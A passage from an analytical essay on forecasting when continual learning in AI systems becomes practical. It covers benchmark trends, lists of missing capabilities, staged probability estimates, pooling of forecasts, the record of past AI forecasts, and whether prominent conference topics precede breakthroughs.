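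Costa also found that revising a test can change its scale. Seven systems had results on both the old and new versions of METR's test, and on a logarithmic scale the differences between them were about 1.2 times as large on the new version. If that held generally, a doubling time of seven months would shrink to 5.8 months without any change in the models. The evidence for this change of scale is weak, since the 95% interval runs from 1.02 to 1.39. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% change would take 20 to 30 systems measured on both versions.

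Costa's third problem was that his record depended heavily on one source. Excluding model releases, 52 of its 71 quantitative results came from METR. These measurements are useful, but they aren't 52 independent confirmations, because any flaw in METR's tasks could affect all of them. Costa chose his sample for this analysis and did not try to cover every system, so the exact shares would differ in another collection. AI companies also have much fuller private records of their own models.

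All three problems are worse for forecasts of continual learning. The most encouraging results come from one organization and one board game. Epoch AI banned a card in September, so a trend line from July to December would connect results from different versions of the test. Costa wants every dated forecast to include a precise target, the version of the test and its link to earlier versions, the exact system and its computing budget, the data that connect the predictor to the outcome, the sources and how far they depend on each other, and a check of the method against past data. That check is hardly possible with only a few months of scores.

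Extrapolating far ahead from a single test is also difficult. Leading benchmarks often reach their ceiling within two years of release, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND review that language models largely drafted and people checked. A test used to extrapolate to 2032 will probably reach its ceiling before then. For continual learning, a trend line is more useful for noticing that progress has sped up or stalled than for predicting the year it becomes practical.

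### Listing what is missing

Another approach is to define the goal and identify which abilities a system still lacks. *AGI's Last Bottlenecks* (Khoja and Hiscott, 2025) divides human-level intelligence into ten broad abilities with equal weight. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. The only area where both scored zero was long-term memory storage, which the essay equates with continual learning.

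Khoja and Hiscott then sorted the gaps by the size of the advance needed to close them. Most would need only ordinary engineering. The larger advances were a "standard breakthrough", like the first reasoning models of 2024, and a "paradigm shift", on the scale of pretrained transformers, the kind of network behind today's language models. They thought continual learning probably needed only a standard breakthrough, but said its timing was the most uncertain of all the gaps. Khoja gave a 50% chance that a public model would score above 95% by the end of 2028, and an 80% chance by the end of 2030. In a later note on the essay, he wrote that newer models had made him more confident.

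A forecast for the whole list implies a minimum probability for each item on it. A model with perfect scores in the other nine areas and nothing in memory would reach only 90%, so passing 95% requires more than half the points for memory. Khoja's forecast therefore implies at least a 50% chance that a model will earn more than half the points on his long-term memory tests by the end of 2028.

Getting these dates from the sorting requires a rate, because the size of a step doesn't determine when someone will take it. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a standard breakthrough arrives every three years on average and that one in three concerns continual learning. The hazard rate is then 1/9 per year, and the chance of a continual learning breakthrough within five years is 1 − e^(−5/9), or 43%. If the current attention raises that share to one in two, the chance is 57%. Karpathy had named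 a similar set of gaps a few days earlier and expected them to take about a decade. He and Khoja mostly agreed about what was missing but disagreed about the rate, which neither derived from data.

Lists can also specify the remedy too narrowly. Khoja and Hiscott dismissed long context windows as a way of faking memory that would not last for weeks, and suggested that durable weight updates might be the solution. Since then, models have begun to show real gains from notes alone. Whether those gains count as closing part of the gap depends on how the list is worded, and a score of zero in 2025 could not show how close the workaround was.

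The UK AI Security Institute's list of AI limitations is more useful for updating a forecast than for making the first one. In *Understanding AI Trajectories*, Heitmann, Hinrichsen and colleagues identified eight limitations of 2025 AI systems and looked for evidence that would show progress on each. One is adaptability, or learning on the job. The institute suggests watching methods like *Self-Adapting Language Models*, in which a model writes its own training material, and especially whether they spread from laboratory demonstrations to real products.

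Suppose a forecaster gives continual learning a 30% chance of arriving before 2030. She thinks that such a product would appear by the end of 2027 with a probability of 60% if the milestone is on its way, and 20% if it is not. If the product appears, her forecast should rise to

(0.3 × 0.6) / (0.3 × 0.6 + 0.7 × 0.2) = 56%.

If it doesn't, the same calculation with 40% and 80% gives 18%. Cursor's suggestion model only partly meets the indicator, because it is in real use but does not direct its own training.

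Both lists come from people who lean toward shorter timelines. The institute says it mostly interviewed experts who believe that scaling up language models will be enough for human-level AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a different scenario, in which developers struggle with continual learning for years. AI systems in 2030 then keep relevant memories and correct their own errors on long tasks but still cannot reliably learn new skills. Forecasts based on such lists need to include some probability that gaps stay open.

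### From a working method to a product

For continual learning to become practical, a method has to work on a frontier model, the developer has to run it for customers at an acceptable cost, the result has to pass safety checks, and the company has to decide to sell it. A forecaster can estimate the probability of each step separately and multiply the probabilities. The figures below are invented and refer to learning through weight updates, with a release before 2030.

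| Stage | Chance of success, if the earlier stages succeed | Chance of getting this far |
|---|---|---|
| A method works on a frontier model | 70% | 70% |
| The developer can serve it at acceptable cost | 70% | 49% |
| It passes safety checks | 80% | 39% |
| The developer releases it | 80% | 31% |

Each probability must assume that the earlier steps have succeeded. A forecaster today might give a release before 2030 only a 31% chance. But a company with a working, affordable and tested system would very probably sell it, so the last row should be 80%. Using 31% there would count the earlier obstacles twice.

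Small errors in the individual figures can change the result substantially. If every figure in the second column were 10 points higher, the result would be 52%, and if they were all 10 points lower, it would be 18%. Adding stages also tends to lower the result. Four stages at 80% give 41%, and eight give 17%, so a forecaster can make almost anything look unlikely by adding more obstacles. Davidson tested versions of his model in which several steps had to succeed in sequence. These versions gave much lower probabilities than the simple model in the early decades, but came within a factor of two of it after that, because most of the steps might already have been completed.

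The table also hides the timing. Suppose the 70% for a working method consists of 25% for 2027, 25% for 2028 and 20% for 2029. An early success leaves more time for the rest, so the chance of a release before 2030 might be 70%, 40% and 20% respectively. The total is

0.25 × 0.70 + 0.25 × 0.40 + 0.20 × 0.20 = 0.315,

or about the same as before. But if 2027 ends without a working method, only the last two terms remain, and the forecast falls to 0.14 / 0.75, or 19%. One uneventful year would remove more than a third of the probability.

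Easing either the cost or the privacy obstacle makes the other worse. If each customer gets separate weights, one customer's secrets can't reach another through the model, and the developer can delete a customer's data by deleting that copy. But a copy of a model with a trillion weights takes up a terabyte at one byte per weight, and chips that serve one customer at a time do far less work for the money, as Patel's estimate showed. Small add-ons such as LoRA might need only a thousandth of the space. If all customers share the weights, serving them is cheap and everyone benefits from what the model learns. But the developer then has to keep a law firm's confidential strategy out of a rival's draft, and can't reliably remove it if the model has absorbed it. Hammond counts avoiding such privacy problems as an advantage of relying on notes.

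Safety checks are difficult because the same weights hold a model's skills and its safety training. *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model gains* (2026) warns that a model could drift into unsafe behavior because malicious users feed it harmful data or because it forgets part of its safety training. One respondent to the 2026 survey of AI safety researchers thought this risk was why AI companies had not introduced continual learning, since they cannot know what users will write. The number of versions to test is also a problem, as a thousand customers with nightly updates would produce 365,000 a year.

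Oxford Martin AIGI suggests several ways to reduce the burden. A regulator could set limits on how far a model may move from the tested version and require new tests only when the model exceeds them. Developers could log what the model learns, or build it so that one part keeps the safety behavior and another learns. None of these ideas is fully developed. A forecaster who puts 80% on this stage is therefore assuming either that such tools will mature within about three years or that companies will release the product with weaker checks.

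The frequent replacement of base models, which Mowshowitz raised as an objection to weight updating, also limits how long a customer's copy can use what it has learned. If a copy needs two months to learn how a customer works and its base model lasts six, the customer has a fully trained assistant for two thirds of the time, but only one third if the base model lasts three months. Developers could avoid much of this loss by saving the customer's past work and training each new model on it before the switch, but they would have to pay for that training each time. That cost is a good reason to expect weight updating to reach customers later than the research alone would suggest, and perhaps to arrive first in narrow products like Cursor's.

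### Combining forecasts

When several people have forecast the same event, averaging their probabilities is a good default, partly because the pooled forecast never has a worse Brier score (squared error, so lower is better) than the forecasters' average. Suppose one forecaster says 20% and another says 60%. If the event happens, their scores are 0.64 and 0.16, an average of 0.40, while the pooled forecast of 40% scores 0.36. If it doesn't happen, their scores average 0.20 and the pooled forecast scores 0.16. The pooled forecast is better by 0.04 either way, because squaring penalizes large errors more than small ones. It may not beat the better forecaster, but nobody knows beforehand who that will be.

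How much pooling helps beyond this depends on whether people make the same mistakes. Suppose each forecaster's error has a standard deviation of 20 percentage points, and the errors of any two forecasters have a correlation of ρ. The average of n forecasts then has an error of

20 × √(ρ + (1 − ρ) / n).

With ten forecasters, the error falls to about 6 points if there is no correlation, but only to 16 if the correlation is 0.6. At that correlation, even a million forecasters could not bring the error below 15.5.

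People who forecast continual learning probably make highly correlated errors, because they listen to the same podcasts, use the same few models and read each other's arguments. Traders on Manifold also see the current price before they bet. Sarma and colleagues note that surveys, prediction markets and models of computing power have all moved toward earlier dates for human-level AI. They treat this agreement as evidence, but say that all the methods share serious weaknesses and that the field has too few settled forecasts to show who is well calibrated.

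Pooling forecasts also requires everyone to answer the same question. In the latest large survey of AI researchers that Sarma and colleagues discuss, the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor. An average of the two dates would not forecast either event. The same problem arises in averaging Patel's date for an AI employee with a market's price for a chatbot that updates its weights.

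Even when forecasts use identical wording, it is better to average the probabilities for each deadline than to average the median dates. The two forecasters described earlier, one with a wide forecast and one with a narrow one, both have a median of 2032. Averaging their probabilities gives 16% by the end of 2029, 50% by the end of 2032 and 76% by the end of 2035, which reflects the wide forecaster's view that an early arrival is quite possible. Taking the geometric mean of their odds instead gives 9% for 2029, because the narrow forecaster's confidence has more influence. The simple average seems safer here, since nobody has shown enough skill at dating this milestone to justify the narrow forecaster's 2% for 2029.

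Davidson similarly pooled models. He gave each way of counting trials a starting weight, set aside 10% for the possibility that human-level AI is impossible, and then reduced the weight of any model under which the record so far was unlikely. Suppose that in mid-2025 a forecaster gave equal weight to two models of continual learning, one that gave a 40% chance of arrival by the end of 2026 and one that gave 5%. If the milestone has not arrived by then, the forecaster should reweight the models in proportion to the chances they gave of that outcome, 60% and 95%. The first model's weight would fall from 50% to 39%, and the second's would rise to 61%.

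Experts might also be less likely to make the same mistakes if they each forecast only the stage they know. Researchers could estimate when a method will work, engineers who run large models could estimate the cost of serving it, and evaluators could estimate how long the safety checks would take. Each group would need to state the year in which it assumes the earlier stages succeeded.

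## How accurate have earlier forecasts of AI milestones been?

Since 2021, forecasts of AI benchmark scores have been too low more often than too high. Forecasts of practical effects have missed in both directions. Prominent people expected driverless taxis and AI radiologists far too early, but forecasters at the start of 2025 expected leading AI companies to earn only about half of what they actually earned. No survey or tournament forecast about continual learning has yet reached the date when it can be checked, so any correction to current forecasts of when it will become practical must rely on these related cases.

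### Dates for human-level AI

In 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a person can do within twenty years. Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 dated predictions of human-level AI for their 2012 paper *How We're Predicting AI*. More than a third of the predictors expected it 15 to 25 years after they made their prediction. Experts' predictions looked much like those of non-experts and like earlier predictions that had already failed.

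This is a good reason to distrust a predicted date that stays the same number of years away, but it is weaker evidence about accuracy than it seems. Human-level AI had not arrived by 2012, so every prediction that Armstrong and Sotala could check had been too early, and no prediction could yet be shown to be too late.

In 2016, 2022 and 2023, the research group AI Impacts also asked machine learning researchers about nearer milestones. The 2016 respondents expected AI to write a good high-school essay by 2026 and to drive a truck by 2027. Chatbots were writing passable school essays by 2023. The 2016 respondents were reasonably well calibrated overall, though games and robotics progressed more slowly than they expected, and language and programming faster. The 2022 respondents, who answered a few months before ChatGPT came out, did worse.

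*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2024), the latest round, shows how unstable the long-range answers are. According to Sarma and colleagues, its median dates were 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labor, 13 and 48 years earlier than those from a survey one year before. At least one of the two surveys' medians for full automation will therefore be wrong by 24 years or more. Changing the wording of a question can also move the answers by 10 to 15 years.

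### Mathematics tests that fell early

Shorter-term forecasts about specific tests are easier to score. In 2021, the Berkeley researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid for a forecasting contest on benchmarks, including MATH, a set of competition problems, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. The forecasters expected the best MATH score to rise from 6.9% to 12.7% by the end of June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. They had not expected it to pass 50% until 2025. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the result was 67.5%. They overestimated progress on robustness, the ability to withstand deliberately altered images.

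One model, Minerva, caused the MATH surprise, and Google published it in the last days of June. If Google had published it slightly later, the 2022 forecast would have looked much better, even though the state of AI would have been the same.

In the same year, 169 people took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. Some were experts on subjects such as AI and pandemics, and others were "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in earlier forecasting tournaments. The tournament asked 172 questions. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* covers the first 38 to resolve, four of which concerned AI tests. The table shows the probabilities each group gave to what happened.

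| Test | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal score at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |

Both groups expected less than they got, and the superforecasters were further off every time. If the four outcomes were independent, the combined evidence would favor the experts by

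(21.4 / 9.3) × (25 / 7.2) × (43.5 / 20.1) × (8.6 / 2.3) ≈ 65 to 1.

The four tests were not independent, however, because language models drove the progress on all of them. Anyone who underestimated language models in 2022 was likely to forecast too little progress on all four. If the table contains only one independent surprise, the evidence favors the experts by between 2 to 1 and 4 to 1, the range of the individual ratios.

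### The forecasts for 2025

AI Digest, a project that explains AI developments to the public, runs a yearly forecasting survey. The 2025 survey had 421 respondents, many of them junior AI professionals, half of whom expected AI to outperform people at every task by 2030. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median forecasts with the results. The last column of the table below divides the actual rise by the forecast rise, so 100% means the forecast was right.

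| Measure | Starting value | Forecast | Result | Actual rise as a share of forecast rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 106% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 78% |
| Cybench (hacking competitions) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 174% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 135% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 102% |
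| Combined yearly revenue rate of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion | 227% |
| Americans who call technology the country's top problem | 0.45% | 2% | 0.625% | 11% |

The benchmark forecasts were far more accurate than those of 2021 and 2022. Two were nearly exact, two were too low and one was too high. Some of the starting values were out of date, since OpenAI's o3 model had already reached 71.7% on SWE-Bench Verified when the survey's reference figures were updated to include it. Measured from that score, models made only 56% of the expected progress on the test.

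The revenue forecast missed by the most. Its starting value was also out of date, but the forecast would have been too low even with the correct one. Epoch AI puts revenue at the end of 2024 at about $6.4 billion, and many respondents expected revenue to double or triple in a year. Tripling would have brought it to $19.2 billion, but it grew 4.8-fold.

Respondents also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its ratings of how dangerous its models were. They gave 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for autonomy and 30% for chemical, biological and nuclear risks. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score is 0.26, about the same as answering 50% every time, though three related questions are too few to show a lack of skill.

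### An expert panel overtaken by events

The Forecasting Research Institute has since built a larger panel. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes monthly surveys of 339 experts from universities, companies and policy organizations, as well as superforecasters and members of the public. In the summer of 2025, the median expert gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve or substantially help to solve one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics. A quarter of experts gave less than 30%.

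On November 20, 2026, the Anthropic mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that he and Claude had proved the Riemann hypothesis, one of those problems. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that the proof is 17 million lines of code and that independent mathematicians had verified it with several proof-checking programs by the next day.

A 60% forecast of something that happens earns a respectable Brier score of 0.16, but the experts expected a much longer wait. If they had spread their 60% over about 15 years at a constant hazard rate, their chance of a solution within the first 1.3 years would have been

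1 − 0.4^(1.3/15) ≈ 8%.

Forecasts made much closer to the event may have been no better. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, quotes the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that a week before the proof came, forecasters still expected it in 2035. Yudkowsky doesn't identify them, so we can't tell from the remark how many held that view or how confident they were.

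The panel also underestimated progress in programming. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research and Development* reports that in one survey wave, the median forecast for 2026 on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro was 14%. A model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. In another wave, between April 20 and May 11, 2026, panelists forecast the longest software task that AI would complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The median expert expected it to rise from 1.5 hours to 3.4. On May 8, with the survey still open, METR added a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for Anthropic's Mythos model, which was 84% of the way from the starting value to the forecast. The institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) notes that more than seven months of the year remained.

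The panel is the only one of these projects known to have asked about continual learning. In its second wave, experts forecast what share of the panel will agree, at the end of 2030, that "limited metacognition and continual learning" is a serious limitation of the best AI systems. Metacognition is a system's awareness of its own thinking, so a panelist could agree because models misjudge their own answers, even if those models learned well on the job. The question also measures expert opinion in 2030, which may lag behind or run ahead of the technology. Repeating it every year would still be useful, because a falling share would show experts changing their minds before any breakthrough was officially recognized.

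AI Digest's 2026 survey covers benchmark scores, revenue, how much AI speeds up developers, and public opinion, according to AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*. None of those headings is continual learning.

### AI 2027, graded by its authors

AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026) compares numerical predictions from the group's own *AI 2027* scenario with what happened. It estimates that progress was about 65% as fast as the scenario described. The scenario predicted a score of 85% on SWE-Bench Verified by mid-2025, but the best real score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue was about $20 billion a year, slightly above the predicted $18 billion, and its valuation reached $500 billion about four months late.

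The 65% is an average of category averages. The authors chose this weighting because 7 of their 15 predictions were about computing power. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%, and the median is 84%.

A later grading, *Q2.5 2026 timelines update* (2026), raised the estimate to 70–90%. Some of that increase may reflect faster progress, but the authors had also dropped older predictions, including those for mid-2025 benchmark scores, which had turned out lower than predicted. They name two clear misses: surveys did not show the expected rise in public concern about AI, and China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort, which happens in mid-2026 in the scenario.

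These self-assessments are unusually detailed and include several results that count against their authors. A scenario in which almost everything goes quickly tends to be too fast rather than too slow, so a pace below 100% is hardly surprising. The more interesting result is that the scenario came close, with events moving at about two thirds of the speed it described even in the less favorable grading.

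*Situational Awareness*, a 2024 essay by the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, predicted human-level AI by 2027. *Situational Awareness a two-year scorecard* (2026) rates three of the essay's major predictions as on track, two as open, two as too early to judge, and one, that open models would fade, as clearly wrong.

### What AI companies predicted

AI companies know about unreleased models, so their forecasts deserve some attention. But those forecasts also help them raise money, so their record should be reported separately from that of the surveys.

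In March 2025, Anthropic told the White House's science office that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. It defined this as AI that matches or exceeds Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines and can carry out tasks lasting days or weeks by itself. In autumn 2025, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, tried to make the prediction testable. It argued that such an AI would be able to do virtually all AI research without human help, and that the prediction will have failed if AI is obviously unable to do this, or to automate most remote office work, by the start of July 2027. Redwood Research gave the prediction a 6% chance of coming true.

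Redwood Research also worked out what would have to happen in the preceding months. In its schedule, AI would speed up Anthropic's research engineers by 1.8 times in March 2026, almost 3 times in June and about 5 times in September, then take over their work completely in December. In April, Anthropic's staff estimated that AI sped up their own coding by 4 times on average, which would be ahead of schedule. But in the later grading of *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo estimated a speedup of only 2 times, which would be behind. He treats 1.04 times as roughly a lower bound, based on a METR study that probably left out some of the people who benefit most from AI. The schedule is Redwood Research's reconstruction, and Anthropic never endorsed it.

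AI is now proving famous theorems, so the mathematics part of Anthropic's definition looks much closer to being met than it did a year ago. But AI does not appear to be doing the work of a whole research staff, which the definition also requires. The forecast has several months left, but Redwood Research's skepticism seems likely to prove correct.

But the skeptic was too cautious about the benchmark. Redwood Research extended METR's trend to predict that AI would complete three-hour tasks 80% of the time by the end of 2026. Mythos reached that level in May, almost eight months early. METR revised its set of tasks in the meantime, which may account for part of the difference. A forecaster can be right that a company's date is too early and still underestimate how fast its models will improve on tests.

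In March 2025, Dario Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, or by September 2025 at the latest, and perhaps essentially all of it by around March 2026. Redwood Research judged in autumn 2025 that the 90% prediction had not come true. In October 2026, Anthropic stated in a securities filing that Claude had written over 90% of the company's code contributions that September, as Infobae reported in "Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September". Anthropic therefore reached the predicted share no more than about a year late. But Amodei's prediction was not limited to his own company, and there is no comparable figure for code worldwide.

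The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of usefulness. Redwood Research points out that in 2025, when Claude probably already wrote most of the code that Anthropic kept, employees reported working only 20 to 40% faster. Forecasts of continual learning that count only weight updates have the same weakness.

### Driverless cars and radiologists

In April 2019, Elon Musk predicted that Tesla would have more than a million robotaxis on the road the following year. Six years later, Waymo was the only company in the United States offering rides in cars that need no human driver within their service area. Murphy and colleagues estimate that it provided about 0.27% of American ride-hailing trips. The median forecast among their experts is 20% in 2030, which would require the share to double every year from the end of 2024.

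Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, said in 2016 that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Software has since become very good at finding particular problems in scans, but American hospitals offered a record number of radiology training places in 2025. Hinton had good reasons to expect better image recognition, but he wrongly assumed that it would quickly make radiologists unnecessary. Radiologists also deal with rare conditions, talk to other doctors and take legal responsibility for the result.

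The last few percent of reliability can take longer to achieve than all the earlier progress. A self-driving car that handles 99% of trips still needs a driver for the rest. Similarly, an AI employee that usually learns from corrections but occasionally learns the wrong lesson needs a supervisor to check all its work.

These cases are well known because the forecasters were famous and their errors were large. Nobody keeps a similar list of cautious forecasts that proved too pessimistic, so a collection of well-known failures will always make forecasters look too optimistic about practical use.

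### Do people overestimate practical use?

Patel (2025) expressed a common belief that models become more impressive at the rate optimists predict but more useful at the rate skeptics predict. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* (Prieto, 2023) provided the first systematic support for this belief. Open Philanthropy commissioned 111 forecasting questions about AI in 2019, and 69 had clear answers by June 2023. Forecasters underestimated benchmark scores and overestimated computing power and the number of research papers. They also slightly overestimated economic measures such as the market value of technology companies, but chance could explain that.

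None of these measures shows whether people found AI useful. Prieto points out that the question about the world's fastest supercomputers has little to do with AI, since those machines mostly run scientific simulations. He also notes that conference deadlines may affect the number of new papers in a six-month period. Across all 69 questions, he found no bias in either direction.

| Record | Benchmark forecasts | Forecasts of practical or economic effects |
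|---|---|---|
| Metaculus tournament, 2019 to 2023 | Too low | Slightly too high, possibly by chance |
| Existential risk tournament, 2022 | Too low on all four tests | No AI results, but too high for green hydrogen and carbon capture |
| AI Digest survey for 2025 | Close on average | Much too low for revenue |
| *AI 2027*, graded in February 2026 | Too high on SWE-Bench Verified | Slightly too low for revenue, too high for valuation and research speedup |
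| Expert panel, 2025 and 2026 | Too low so far | Not yet due |

The belief is a poor fit for revenue, the table's most direct measure of customer demand for AI. Ajeya Cotra, an AI forecasting researcher who placed third in the AI Digest survey, wrote on the blog Planned Obsolescence that she had been somewhat too optimistic about benchmarks and much too pessimistic about revenue. She calls this the reverse of the conventional wisdom.

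Forecasts have more often been too optimistic when they predicted that AI would take over a whole activity. *AI 2027* overestimated how much AI was speeding up research in 2025, and its forecasters have since lowered their estimate of the speedup even at the start of the scenario. A randomized trial by METR found that experienced programmers took longer to finish tasks when they could use the AI tools of early 2025. Driverless taxis and the automation of radiology have also taken longer than forecast. People will pay for a tool long before it can replace the person using it, so revenue can grow faster than expected while full automation comes late.

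The climate questions in the 2022 tournament suggest that the problem is not unique to AI. The superforecasters expected green hydrogen to cost $4.50 per kilogram in 2024 and the experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Products that depend on factories, regulators and customers' habits can be delayed in more ways than improvements in test scores can.

### Who forecasts best?

Among the 2022 participants, experts were more accurate than superforecasters on AI questions, but the two groups were almost equally accurate across all 38 resolved questions. Both were much more accurate than educated members of the public. The average participant was less accurate than two very simple methods, one that assumed nothing would change and one that extended the current trend. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy considerably, making it slightly more accurate than the no-change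 method but not more accurate than extending the trend.

Crowds competing for prize money didn't do especially well on AI either. In the Metaculus tournament, about 70% of the combined forecasts beat a guess that spread the probability evenly over the range of possible answers. The average logarithmic score (higher is better) was 0.70, compared with 2.17 for all such questions on the site. Forecasts made two years ahead were no less accurate than those made less than a year ahead. That is mildly encouraging for short forecasts, but it isn't evidence about forecasts for 2032.

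AI systems have not yet overtaken the best human forecasters. *AI forecasting in 2026* lists four quarterly contests on Metaculus from mid-2024 to mid-2025 in which professional forecasters scored higher than AI systems, three times by more than chance would explain. The professionals won again in 2026, according to Metaculus' *FutureEval spring results*. These contests include questions such as next month's gasoline price, so they mostly test how well forecasters gather and judge recent information, which is a different task from predicting, years ahead, when a research breakthrough will happen.

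In the AI Digest survey, respondents who expected human-level AI by 2030 predicted the next year about as accurately as those who expected it later. In the 2022 tournament, short-term accuracy likewise showed no relationship to beliefs about long-term dangers. Accurate forecasts for 2025 are therefore weak evidence that the same person's forecasts for 2032 are right.

Published scorecards often omit the information needed to compare forecasters. The State of AI Report, a yearly review of the field, has graded 69 of its own forecasts since 2018, with 33 correct, 13 partly correct and 23 wrong. Without a probability for each forecast, readers can't tell whether this 48% success rate reflects excellent results on bold predictions or poor results on safe ones.

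### How much to correct a forecast

Even a long list of missed benchmark forecasts justifies only a modest correction, because most of the misses have the same cause. Suppose a forecaster gives a 30% chance that, before 2030, an AI system will pass the continual learning test proposed earlier. She thinks there is a 50% chance that forecasts like hers are unbiased, a 25% chance that their odds are three times too low, and a 25% chance that they are three times too high. Averaging over these possibilities gives 32%, so at first her uncertainty about bias barely changes her forecast.

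She then looks at the four AI outcomes in the 2022 tournament, which the experts gave an average probability of about 25%. If forecasters' odds were three times too low, the true chance of each outcome was 50%. If they were three times too high, it was 10%. Before updating her beliefs about bias, she must decide how many separate surprises the four outcomes represent.

| How she counts the four outcomes | Chance that the odds were three times too low | Corrected forecast |
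|---|---|---|
| One surprise | 45% | 40% |
| Four independent surprises | 89% | 53% |

The first row seems much closer to the truth. The outcomes came from one technology over about three years, and Steinhardt's contest covered an earlier part of the same advance. Adding the Riemann hypothesis and the 2026 programming results strengthens the case, but they too depend on language models that improved faster than people expected. Including driverless cars and radiology, the record contains perhaps three to five separate episodes.

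Even raising a forecast made today from 30% to 40% may be too much. The AI Digest respondents had seen the earlier surprises, and their forecasts for 2025 were close on most benchmarks. Anyone who has already raised a forecast because of the past five years would be counting the same evidence twice by raising it again for that reason.

This correction applies to a test with a score. For an AI that learns whole jobs as people do, the closest precedents are driverless cars, radiology and the research speedup in *AI 2027*, all of which came later than predicted. The *AI 2027* grades allow a rough estimate of the delay. *AI 2027* predicted a frontier model with daily weight updates in early 2027, about 22 months after publication. At 65% of the predicted pace, those 22 months become 34, and the date moves to early 2028. At 70 to 90%, it falls between spring and late 2027. But none of the graded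 predictions measured learning from experience, so the estimate holds only if continual learning has slipped by as much as everything else.

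## Do prominent conference topics reliably precede breakthroughs?

Prominent topics at machine learning conferences are probably more likely than others to lead to something useful. But the decisive result has often appeared before a topic becomes prominent, and a topic can stay prominent for years without a breakthrough. Continual learning was already among the twenty most common topics at a leading conference in 2022.

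Some researchers nevertheless treat growing attention to a topic as a sign that it will soon become practical. In a keynote abstract for CoLLAS 2025, a conference on continual learning, Chan suggested that, with more researchers focusing on the field, AI agents that learn continually might soon be widely used.

That reasoning rests on a testable claim. The test is to compare topics that were prominent in a given year at NeurIPS, ICML or ICLR, the three leading general conferences on machine learning, with topics that were not, by the share of each group that led to a widely used advance within five years. This requires counting both successes and failures in each group. Remembering successes such as the transformer gives only one of those four counts, and few people could list the topics that were equally popular in the same year and led nowhere.

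### Filling all four cells

ICLR is the easiest of the three to study because it makes every submission public, including the rejected ones. *The AI Conference Peer Review Crisis Demands Author Feedback and Reviewer Rewards* (2025) ranks the twenty most common keywords on ICLR submissions for each year from 2018 to 2025. Thirteen keywords joined the list between 2019 and 2022. Papers are submitted in the autumn before the conference, so research on all thirteen topics has now had about five years to produce a breakthrough.

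Two of the topics, computer vision and stochastic gradient descent (the standard way of training networks), are too general to grade. A third, federated learning, trains a shared model on many people's devices without collecting their data. Google's phone keyboard used it years before the topic joined the list. Excluding these three leaves ten for the top row of the table. A topic counts as a success if products with millions of users came to depend on it within the five years.

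| | Led to wide use | Did not |
|---|---|---|
| In ICLR's top 20 | Transformers, self-supervised learning, contrastive learning, graph neural networks, variational autoencoders | Meta-learning, continual learning, interpretability, robustness, adversarial robustness |
| Outside the top 20 | Diffusion models, scaling, reasoning models | Capsule networks and a great many others |

Five of the 11 prominent topics led to a new use, if federated learning is counted as one that didn't. The successes include self-supervised learning, in which a model predicts hidden parts of its data. Developers use it to pretrain language models. Contrastive learning teaches a model to match related items, such as pictures and captions, and early image generators used it to interpret prompts. Google Maps uses graph neural networks to predict travel times. Variational autoencoders, which compress data, left the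 list after one year, but the image generator Stable Diffusion used one in 2022.

Meta-learning is the hardest topic to grade because its researchers' goal was met but most of their proposed methods did not succeed. They wanted models that could learn a new task from a few examples, and most of them designed special training methods for this. In 2020, GPT-3 could do it after ordinary pretraining at very large scale. "Language Models are Few-Shot Learners", the paper that introduced GPT-3, describes this as a kind of meta-learning.

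The bottom row is less complete. Diffusion models, which generate images by removing noise step by step, joined the top 20 only after image generators had become popular. Capsule networks, which Geoffrey Hinton and two colleagues introduced in 2017 as a better way for networks to represent the parts of an object, got a lot of press but never reached the top 20. Neither did neural architecture search, which automates the design of networks. Google used it to design image-recognition models for phones, which was a real but modest success, so the topic could go in either column.

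The number of obscure topics matters as much as the examples. *Learning representations of learning representations* (González-Márquez and Kobak, 2024) sorts ICLR submissions using the 200 most frequent keywords, which suggests roughly 180 recognizable topics outside the top 20 at any time. If 10 of those had led to wide use, the success rate would be about 6%, compared with 45% for the prominent topics. The figure of 10 is invented, and several of the prominent topics overlap, but the true gap is probably large. Even a large gap would not show that conferences give early warning, because a topic can become prominent after researchers discover that it works.

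### Attention often follows the result

The dates suggest that this is common. In the table, an ICLR year refers to papers that authors submitted the previous autumn.

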